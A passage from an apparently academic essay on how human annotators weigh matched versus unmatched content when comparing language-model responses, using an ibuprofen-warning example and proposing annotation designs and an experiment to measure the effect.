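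For answers on an academic Reddit forum, answering the core question scored 0.248, and the share of facts that gave additional helpful information scored 0.193. Without ties, a score of 0.193 means the response with the larger share won about 60% of the time. People evidently gave additional information some weight. We don't know whether they gave it less weight than they would have given a matched difference of equal value, because Oh and colleagues didn't record what the other answer contained.

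A consistent preference in a fairly small set of pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, up from 8.9%, on a safety test where guessing would score 25%.

Reward models can also exaggerate such preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and asked people to compare 100 pairs of each kind. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, a response with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels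 as human, though the collection also includes synthetic data.

### Length as a difficulty for the hypothesis

People often prefer longer answers, which usually contain more unmatched content, meaning content that the other answer lacks. If annotators neglect unmatched content, longer answers should gain little from it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings, which participants gave after sending one prompt to up to four models. Ratings were associated at least as strongly with features such as length, formatting and refusals as with text measures of the qualities participants had called important.

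People don't always prefer longer responses. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, chosen and rejected responses were equally long. Longer responses are also often better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgments with scoring rubrics, people chose the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time. That output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the choices could reflect either quality or length. In a follow-up, the researchers had a model rewrite the weaker output until it was longer than the better one, then asked the same annotators to judge again. They note that even this doesn't isolate length, because the longer version may also contain more useful analysis.

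This objection may not defeat the hypothesis, because length is itself a shared attribute, and an annotator can see which of two responses is longer before reading either. An annotator could then reward answer B for being longer while giving its bleeding warning little weight. Some PRISM participants seem to judge length directly. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. But requests for "more detail" counted as requests for length, so some of these participants may have wanted content.

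If people like length for its own sake, they should also like padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to add length without substance, and the average correlation of −0.12 suggests that people don't like such changes much. But that average covers all five features, not just length, and the padding also added some information. Their example expands a short sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol.

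Another explanation, suggested by the college ratings, is that people may give unmatched content some credit just for being there but distinguish less sharply between good additions and poor ones. Longer answers would then win more often because they contain more items.

All these explanations predict that longer answers will often win, so more data on length can't distinguish between them. A better test would hold length fixed and vary whether the content is matched. Researchers could adapt the earlier idea of adding a weak warning to answer A by writing two versions of A with the same number of words as B, one ending with the weak warning and the other with filler.

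The table shows B's predicted share of choices, assuming A's clearer layout is worth 1, the strong warning 1.5, the weak warning 0.25 and the filler 0.

| B's opponent | Annotators give the warning full weight | Annotators give unmatched content half weight |
|---|---|---|
| A with filler | 62% | 44% |
| A with a weak warning | 56% | 56% |

If annotators choose B more often when it is compared with the version that has the weak warning, length can't be the reason, since all three answers are equally long.

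### Reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference

The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators explained their choices in writing, so researchers can look for matched and unmatched differences in their reasons. Wang and colleagues collected 24,698 usable explanations, averaging about four sentences each, and 97.8% of them mention both responses.

Researchers could code these reasons much as Markman and Medin coded people's justifications for choosing video games. The wording alone would be misleading, however. An annotator who writes that B "is more complete" seems to compare the answers on a shared attribute, but B may be more complete only because it contains the warning. Coders would therefore need to label both the wording and the underlying difference in the texts, as in these invented examples:

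| Possible reason | Wording | Difference in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| "A's dosing instructions are easier to follow" | Matched | Matched |
| "B warns about blood thinners" | Unmatched | Unmatched |
| "B is more complete" | Matched | Unmatched |
| "A and B both cover the dose, but A uses a list" | Matched | Matched |

To label the texts, coders could break each response into single facts, as Oh and colleagues did, then match the corresponding facts and list the ones left over. They would also have to count the differences of each kind in each pair of responses. If two responses have two differences between matched facts and ten unmatched facts, annotators who mention two of each have covered all the differences between matched facts but only a fifth of the unmatched facts.

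The published counts can't substitute for this coding. Wang and colleagues had a language model check which qualities each explanation discussed, and 61.4% discussed "correctness or completeness", a category that includes both a false dose and a missing warning.

The guidelines also influenced what annotators wrote. The guidelines ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and described incomplete answers as less correct. They also said to penalise irrelevant extra information and to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal. Two of the sample explanations praise a response for its "additional" facts or information. Reading these samples may have led annotators to mention unmatched content more often, whether or not it affected their choices.

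Even perfect coding of the explanations would reveal only the reasons people give, which can differ from the weights they use. Only 5.9% of the explanations mention stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mention agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators who knew that style shouldn't matter might have left it out of their explanations even when it affected their judgments.

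PRISM allows a direct comparison because participants rated how much various qualities had mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings reflected how participants perceived the chosen response more than its measurable features. Someone may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was helpful, without knowing that it seemed helpful because it contained a list.

Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations in Community Alignment with the features they had found in each pair of responses. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's roughly four active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations therefore contain some information about how the responses differ, but they match the active features only loosely.

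Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out a comparison before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1% on a standard test of reward models, while models trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. If the explanations had captured what drove the choices, they might have raised the score. The lower score is weak evidence that they didn't, because a model that has to write a paragraph can also make more kinds of mistakes.

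### The absence of a direct test

No published study appears to have classified the differences between language-model responses as alignable or nonalignable, either in the texts or in annotators' reasons. Movva and colleagues come closest, but their method subtracts one response from the other, which removes the information needed for this classification. After subtraction, a pair in which one response has one warning and the other has none can look the same as a pair in which one has three and the other has two.

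Their regression could be extended to estimate separate weights for matched and unmatched features, as Slovic and MacPhillamy did for students' scores. For a single feature, it has the form

$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma L)$$

where *z* is how much more of the feature A has than B, *L* is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers to estimate. Let *s* be 1 if both responses have the feature to some degree and 0 if only one does. Adding a term gives

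$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\delta sz+\gamma L)$$

The feature's weight is then β when only one response has it and β + δ when both do. For a feature that people value, a positive δ means it counts for more when both responses have it.

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues have already used a language model to judge which response in each pair showed a feature more, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. The model could also record whether the other response showed the feature at all.

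A positive δ wouldn't prove that alignability caused it. Adding a warning and improving one are hard to put on the same scale. Pairs in which both responses contain warnings also tend to come from riskier prompts, where people may care more about warnings of any kind. Comparing different pairs of responses to the same prompt would control for risk, and datasets with four responses per prompt, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, contain many such pairs.

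## Comparison designs and the evidence for each

Developers can change how they collect comparisons without first knowing how large the alignability effect is. They could have annotators score each response before comparing, give annotators a shared list of criteria, choose simpler pairs, mark unmatched content, or vary which responses each one is compared with and record how long each choice takes. Nobody appears to have tested any of these changes on alignable and nonalignable differences, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

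### Scoring each response before comparing

An annotator could read and score ibuprofen answers A and B separately, then choose between them side by side. Scoring each answer alone makes the annotator judge how much the bleeding warning matters without a clearer layout beside it to draw attention away.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar order for SearchLLM, a search assistant on the Chinese social platform RedNote. Annotators saw the user's query, the candidate responses and the notes the search engine had retrieved. They first scored each response on requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format, then ranked the responses side by side.

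The project had no group that ranked without scoring first, so it can't show whether scoring first helps. The finished assistant did better than its predecessor with real users. For example, the share of sessions in which people stayed on an answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%. But the developers had also changed the training method, so any of the changes could be responsible.

The screen also seems to have shown the candidate responses together while annotators scored them. Kivetz and Simonson tentatively found that preference cycles persist when people rate two options on the same page, which suggests that showing responses together weakens the protection. Hiding answer B until the annotator has scored answer A would be safer.

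Wu and colleagues controlled more carefully for a different influence, the automatic evaluator's reasoning. One group of annotators scored responses without seeing it, another group saw it, and senior experts decided when the groups disagreed. Developers could likewise send a pair to an expert when an annotator scores B higher but chooses A. Many such conflicts would come from noise or tied scores, but some should arise because annotators gave less weight, when comparing, to a warning that only one response contained.

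Each pair now needs two scores as well as a choice, though the final comparison should go faster because the annotator already knows both texts. The main new risk is that the scores anchor the choice. An annotator who reads answer A alone may fail to think of blood thinners, give A a high score, and then stick to that score after seeing B's warning about them.

Reading order matters for the same reason, because anyone who reads B first knows about blood thinners by the time they reach A. Half the annotators should therefore read A first, and the other half should read B first. If A gets lower scores from people who have already read B, annotators who read A alone don't notice what it leaves out.

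### Scoring both responses on a common list

Another option is to give annotators a list of attributes, such as "clarity of the dose" and "warnings about interactions", and have them score both answers on each one. Answer A might get 4 for clarity and 0 for warnings, and answer B 2 and 4. The missing warning is now a low score on a shared attribute, and the annotator has to look for a warning in both answers.

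Herrmann, Heitmann and colleagues (2009), in *Consumer decision making and variety of offerings*, provide some evidence that labels can make nonalignable differences seem alignable. In two experiments with a virtual car configurator, they found that the effect of product variety on customers' decisions depended on whether the attributes were alignable. Relabelling the options easily produced what they call "pseudoalignability". For instance, a manufacturer might sell heated seats and a parking camera as two levels of "comfort".

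That result suggests that the options became easier to compare, but not that the judgments became more accurate. The word "comfort" makes heated seats and a camera easier to compare without helping a buyer judge what either is worth. Similarly, an annotator can easily see the difference between scores of 0 and 4 for warnings, but can't tell from the scores how much it matters relative to a 2-point difference in clarity.

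Someone has to supply those weights. If annotators still make the overall choice, they can go on overweighting clarity. If developers combine the scores themselves, the result depends on their formula. Wu and colleagues separate basic requirements, with scores *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, from softer objectives such as richness and conciseness. The reward is

$$R=U\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

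where *U* is a weighted average of the scores on the softer objectives, *m* is the number of basic requirements and δ is 0.01. Their list has nine basic requirements. A response that scores 0 on one of them and 1 on the other eight keeps (0.01/1.01)<sup>1/9</sup>, or about 60%, of the reward it would otherwise get.

Answer A would lose about 40% of its reward if a list like this included interaction warnings as a basic requirement, much less if it included them as one softer objective among many, and nothing if nobody had thought to list them.

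The SearchLLM project also compared three ways of automating such judgments. The first was a language model that wrote out its reasoning and then gave scores. The second generated a list of criteria for each query and scored responses against it. The third, the project's own system, used a fixed list of criteria, and experts repeatedly corrected its scoring. The table shows each method's agreement with human experts.

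| What the system judged | Reasoning, then scores | Generated list | Fixed list, corrected by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 70.9% | 72.1% | 86.5% |
| Whether claims had support | 52.9% | 66.8% | 91.9% |
| Conflicts among sources | 79.0% | 70.5% | 90.8% |
| Quality of planning | 84.7% | 73.7% | 89.5% |

Having a list doesn't guarantee better judgments. The generated lists helped a great deal with unsupported claims, barely changed agreement on overall preference, and made the other two judgments worse. The experts' corrections may explain why the fixed list did so well, although the systems also differed in other ways. All three systems were also language models, which don't skim as annotators do.

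An annotator given a list of five criteria will reasonably assume that those five are what matters, and may overlook a warning that fits none of them. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids a detailed preset list. Its system starts from a broad criterion, uses a language model to pick out the relevant passages, and labels what each passage does. In an explanation of T cells for a young child, one passage describes the cells as shooting microscopic guns. The system labels it "personification" under engagement and "war-related imagery" under age-appropriateness, a problem that the person who wrote the criteria might not have foreseen.

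Ten practitioners tried both the system and a version that gave only overall scores with explanations. With the labelled passages, they found 48% more cases in which the automatic evaluation was inconsistent or disagreed with their judgment. This supports looking at responses in smaller pieces. It is weaker evidence about preset lists, because the comparison version didn't use one and the participants were checking an automatic evaluator rather than choosing between responses.

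The method also has a weakness: it can only label passages that exist, so omissions don't lower an answer's score. The overall score is the share of labelled passages rated positive. Suppose answer A has three clear dosing lines, all rated positive, but no warning, while answer B has a warning rated positive and one tangled sentence rated negative. A scores 100% and B scores 50%.

Developers could fix this by pooling the labels from both answers and scoring each answer on the pooled list. "Warns about blood thinners" would enter the list because of B, and A would get a zero for it. Pooling would also catch content that the writers of a preset list overlooked.

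Pooling doesn't remove the other problems with lists. If all entries count equally, a list with four entries on style and one on safety gives style 80% of the total. Unless the scale describes the difference, annotators can give a stock reminder to consult a doctor the same tick as a specific warning. Some omissions are correct, so annotators also need a way to record that a criterion doesn't apply, such as a warning about drug interactions in a simple recipe. Lists also add work, since scoring two responses on five criteria takes ten scores per pair.

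### Pairs that differ in one respect

Developers could test a warning and a clearer layout in separate comparisons, so that annotators don't have to weigh one against the other. An editor would add the bleeding warning to a copy of answer A, and annotators would compare the copy with the original. Because the warning would be the only difference, they couldn't choose based on layout. Other annotators would compare answer A with a copy whose dosing instructions are harder to follow.

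Isolating the warning helps only if it was losing weight because the clearer layout drew raters' attention away from it. If raters always give unmatched content half weight, the warning produces log-odds of only 0.75 even when it is the only difference, while the clearer layout produces log-odds of 1. A reward model that learned both results would still score answer A above answer B by 0.25.

Pairs that differ in only one respect could show whether annotators discount unmatched content everywhere or only when it competes with another difference. Suppose that, in isolation, A's advantage has log-odds of 1.0 and B's unmatched warning has log-odds of 0.75. Addition then predicts +0.25 for A against B, and observing that value would suggest that annotators discount unmatched content everywhere. If the warning instead has log-odds of 1.5 in isolation, addition predicts −0.5, and an observed +0.25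 would mean that competition between the differences reduced the warning's effect.

The closest experiment on near-identical texts is in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025). Their tool, Mocha, helps people teach a model to sort text into categories. After a user labels a sentence, a language model writes close variants that still fit the rule the sorting model has learned but probably belong in a different category. Gebreegziabher and colleagues compare this to testing a definition of "sandwich" that requires meat by asking about grilled cheese.

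In a study with 18 participants, Mocha made annotation more efficient and helped the model learn what users meant. But participants assigned categories, which doesn't require weighing one merit against another. Mocha also highlighted the changes in each variant, so the benefit may have come partly from the highlighting.

Researchers have also studied how large the preference differences in a reward model's training set should be. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most pairs get a single label. If 60% of people would choose one response, a single label makes the preference look certain. Estimating the true share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 97 labels for an evenly split pair and 35 for one split 90 to 10.

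Since that is too expensive, Lin and colleagues select pairs instead. They train a first reward model on all the data, use it to score both responses in each pair, and discard pairs whose scores are close. Reward models trained on the remaining pairs had better calibrated accuracy, which is the accuracy their own score gaps predict. GPT-4 also rated the language models trained against them as better. The results held for three open models.

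They also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest reward gaps, but for fewer than 40% of those in the fifth with the smallest. The reward gap is therefore some indication of how clear-cut a pair is, at least to a language model.

The mathematical argument in the paper is less convincing than these experiments. It gives the average squared error from using single labels as

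$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p)+(1-\mathrm{E}(p))^2\big]\times \mathrm{E}(\Delta^2)$$

where *p* is the chance that the better response wins and Δ is the gap in scores. Lin and colleagues conclude that large, consistent gaps reduce the error, because they shrink the part in brackets. But larger gaps also increase the other part. Under the Bradley–Terry model *p* depends on Δ, and the error for one pair is Δ²/(1 + *e*<sup>Δ</sup>)². That is zero when the responses are tied, rises until the gap is about 1.3, and only then falls.

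The size of the gap in value between two responses is also separate from the number of differences between them. Filtering by gap could make alignability harder to study, because the gap comes from a reward model that has learned the annotators' own weights. The ibuprofen pair has a learned gap of only 0.25, so the filter would probably drop it. That would remove a misleading label, but also evidence about warnings of moderate value.

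Single-difference pairs take more work to make than ordinary ones because someone has to write each edit and check that nothing else has changed. Changing only one thing is difficult when the edit adds content, since adding a warning, for example, also makes the answer longer. The edits may also reveal what is being tested. An annotator who sees two answers that are identical except for one extra sentence might approve of that sentence merely because it is there. A batch should therefore include some useless additions, and developers should check that annotators reject them.

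### Marking what only one response contains

Software could match the corresponding parts of two responses and highlight whatever is left over. For the ibuprofen pair, it would highlight the warning in answer B and ideally add a marker in answer A showing that the warning has no counterpart there. An annotator could then no longer overlook the warning, but might still give it too little weight.

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways to find similarities and differences among responses. They are meant for collections of tens to hundreds of responses, and each would need changes to handle a pair.

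Exact Matches finds the longest strings of text that responses share, splits them at the ends of sentences, discards short ones and highlights the best of those that remain. It highlights at most 12 passages or half the number of responses, whichever is smaller, so with two responses it highlights at most one.

Unique Words scores each word by how often it occurs in a response and how few other responses contain it. The standard formula is

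$$\text{score}=\text{count}\times\log\frac{N}{d}$$

where *N* is the number of responses and *d* is the number that contain the word. With two responses, a word in both scores zero, and only words found in one response can stand out. In answer B these would include "bleeding" and "thinner". They could also include "milligrams" if answer A writes "mg", so the method confuses new content with new wording.

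The third method, Positional Diction Clustering, is the most promising because it works with whole sentences. It starts with each sentence in its own group, then merges groups whose sentences share enough words and occur at similar points in their responses. At least 70% of the sentences in a merged group must come from different responses. A sentence with no match stays in its own group, as the bleeding warning should.

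That 70% rule works poorly when only two responses are compared. A group of three sentences can't satisfy it, because at most two of the three (67%) can come from different responses, so each sentence can be matched with only one other. If answer A gives dosing instructions on three lines and answer B gives the same information in one sentence, at most one of A's lines could be matched with that sentence, and the other two would look like content that B lacks. A tool for annotators would have to match facts rather than sentences.

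Gero and colleagues tested their interface against a plain list of responses with 24 students. In one task, participants chose one of nine rewrites of an email and edited it. The interface did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. In the other task, they looked for differences between two models across 50 responses. They found more differences with the interface and also worked longer, an average of 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8.

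The email task is more relevant to annotation because it involved choosing between responses, and the interface had no clear benefit there. People who compared the models got better at finding differences, which is what an annotator who overlooks a warning needs. But the study didn't measure how much weight they gave those differences.

Highlighting the wrong text could make the neglect worse. Exact Matches colours the text that responses share, and Positional Diction Clustering gives matched sentences the same colour, so the bleeding warning could be the only uncoloured text on the screen. If colour draws attention, annotators would focus even more on the matched content.

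The participants' comments suggest that people don't always respond that way. One participant "didn't read the sentence completely" when it was highlighted as similar to an earlier one. Another said that "if it's not color coded at all then it's probably a unique thing". Both habits would leave more attention for the warning. But skipping matched sentences is risky, because two nearly identical sentences might give different daily limits.

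Mocha's display instead shows unchanged text in grey and changed text in black, which is closer to what annotators need. However, Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed it to emphasize alignable differences, and a display for annotators would have to emphasize unmatched additions at least as much as substitutions.

Highlighting takes little effort once the software works. But it could overcorrect, because the software can't distinguish a vital warning from padding and would highlight both. If highlighting raises the weight of all unmatched content, a language model could learn to pad its answers. Researchers would need to check that highlighting increases the effect of good additions more than the effect of poor ones.

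### Varying the opponents

Answer B's bleeding warning is matched only when the other response also contains a warning, so developers could compare B with several responses, some with warnings and some without. B's score would not then depend on one unlucky pairing, and analysts would have the mix of matched and unmatched pairs they need to detect the distortion.

Experiments have not yet shown that varied opponents produce better reward models, so the argument for them relies on the earlier calculations about missing pairs. They also require more labelling, because covering all the pairs among four responses takes six comparisons instead of a single choice of the best.

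Averaging over opponents doesn't restore the warning's full value, because judges still underweight it whenever the other answer has none. The scores also depend on the mix of opponents, so developers should record which opponents each response was compared with and keep near-copies out of the pool.

### Recording decision time

A choice shows which response the annotator prefers but not by how much, though the time it took may partly indicate how strong the preference is. In the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster toward the preferred option's boundary, so decisions take less time.

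*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries at +½ and −½. If *v* is the drift per second, the average position when people decide is *v* times the average decision time, E(*t*). If they choose A with probability *p*, that average position is also ½*p* − ½(1 − *p*), or *p* − ½. Therefore

$$v=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\mathrm{E}(t)}$$

Suppose two people each choose A 60% of the time, but one takes twice as long. If their decision boundaries are the same, the slower person has half the drift, which their choices alone would not reveal. The paper shows that a model given only choices as examples can't in general adapt to a new person's reward parameters, and that adding decision times removes this limitation.

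Xing used an existing set of 31,854 perceptual choices by 25 people to test how much information decision times carry. On each trial, a participant saw two rotated bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the options, which ranged from 0 to 3 steps in either direction.

Xing measured information in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to settle the outcome of a fair coin flip. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Decision time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

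Decision times therefore contained a little information about the gap size that individual choices lacked. Identifying one of four equally likely gap sizes would take two bits, and a single decision time supplied less than 2% of that. Participants also differed widely in their sensitivity to the gap. The slope relating the gap to the log-odds of a choice was six times as steep for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive, so a developer who pooled everyone's choices would be mixing very different measurements.

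*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to use decision times when some people are slower than others. The method ranks choices by speed only within similar groups, such as the choices of one annotator, and uses the order of the times rather than their exact values. If that annotator takes 20, 40 and 90 seconds over three pairs, the reward model learns to put the largest score gap on the 20-second pair and the smallest on the 90-second pair.

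In simulations, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method while using 61% to 83% as much data. However, the decision times were also simulated, and for language data, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators instead of time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss function that keeps small errors in the estimated times from biasing the reward.

Using decision time to infer preference strength might make the alignability problem worse. An annotator who overlooks the bleeding warning sees only that answer A is clearer and chooses it quickly and easily. One who notices the warning has to weigh it against the layout and takes longer. ResponseRank would treat the careless choice of A as the stronger preference because it was faster. This is plausible, since Kivetz and Simonson's participants found choices slightly easier when they picked the option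 that was better on the shared attribute.

More generally, drift reflects only the evidence that people use to decide. If annotators give the warning half weight, their decision times should reflect the half-weighted difference too. Xing hopes that decision time can help distinguish close pairs from those with a hidden difference. The perceptual data don't test this, because participants could see all the relevant information on every trial.

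Long texts also pose a practical difficulty, because reading time can obscure small differences in decision time. The average times for bars differed by less than a second, while Feng and colleagues' annotators spent more than ten minutes on each harder pair and must have spent much of that time reading. Developers could start the clock after the annotator has read both responses, or compare times only among pairs of similar length. Many platforms already log decision times, so trying this would take little extra work.

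Eye tracking would be more expensive but more informative about neglect, because it could show whether an annotator ever looked at the bleeding warning, which can't be determined from the choice or the time taken. In Xing's analysis, each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step increase in the true gap. This doesn't show that looking caused the choice, since people may look longer at whatever they are about to choose.

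### An experiment that would measure the effect

A direct test would keep the considered difference between two answers the same and change only whether the differences are matched. The table shows one such test, in which answer A's clearer layout is worth 1 in both conditions.

| Condition | Warning in A | Warning in B | Considered difference (A minus B) | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
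| All differences matched | Weak, worth 0.5 | Strong, worth 2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Warning unmatched | None | Worth 1.5 | −0.5 | 56% |

The predictions assume that annotators give unmatched content half weight. If they gave both kinds of difference full weight, they would choose A 38% of the time in both conditions.

The number of judgments needed in each condition, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, is roughly

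$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With unrounded shares of 37.8% and 56.2%, the experiment would need about 111 judgments per condition. If the effect were milder, with unmatched content getting 80% of full weight, the share choosing A would rise only from 38% to 45%, and the experiment would need about 718.

These figures assume independent judgments, but each annotator would probably judge several pairs. If each annotator makes *k* judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 111 to 211. The researchers would also need many topics besides ibuprofen, since hundreds of judgments of one pair reveal little about other pairs.

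Setting the considered values is the hardest part. Pharmacists could estimate, for each version, how many of 10,000 readers would take a wrong dose or miss a dangerous interaction, and how serious each mistake would be. This would put layout and warnings on a common scale without asking anyone to compare the two answers directly. Errors in these estimates could still be mistaken for the effect. If the true difference in the unmatched condition were −0.2 instead of −0.5, the share choosing A would rise to 45% without any bias. Using many topics would help only if the errors varied by topic, so the researchers should also run the weak-warning test, which doesn't require measuring a warning's value.

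Each annotator should see only one version of a topic, and corresponding answers should have the same number of words in both conditions. The instructions should be the same as for the weak-warning test, and a question after each choice should check whether the annotator read the warning.

To test the designs, researchers could run both conditions of the same experiment again with, for example, a common list of criteria, and see whether the gap between the conditions shrinks. If a design removed an 18-point gap completely, detecting that would take about 219 independent judgments in each of the four groups, or 876 in all.
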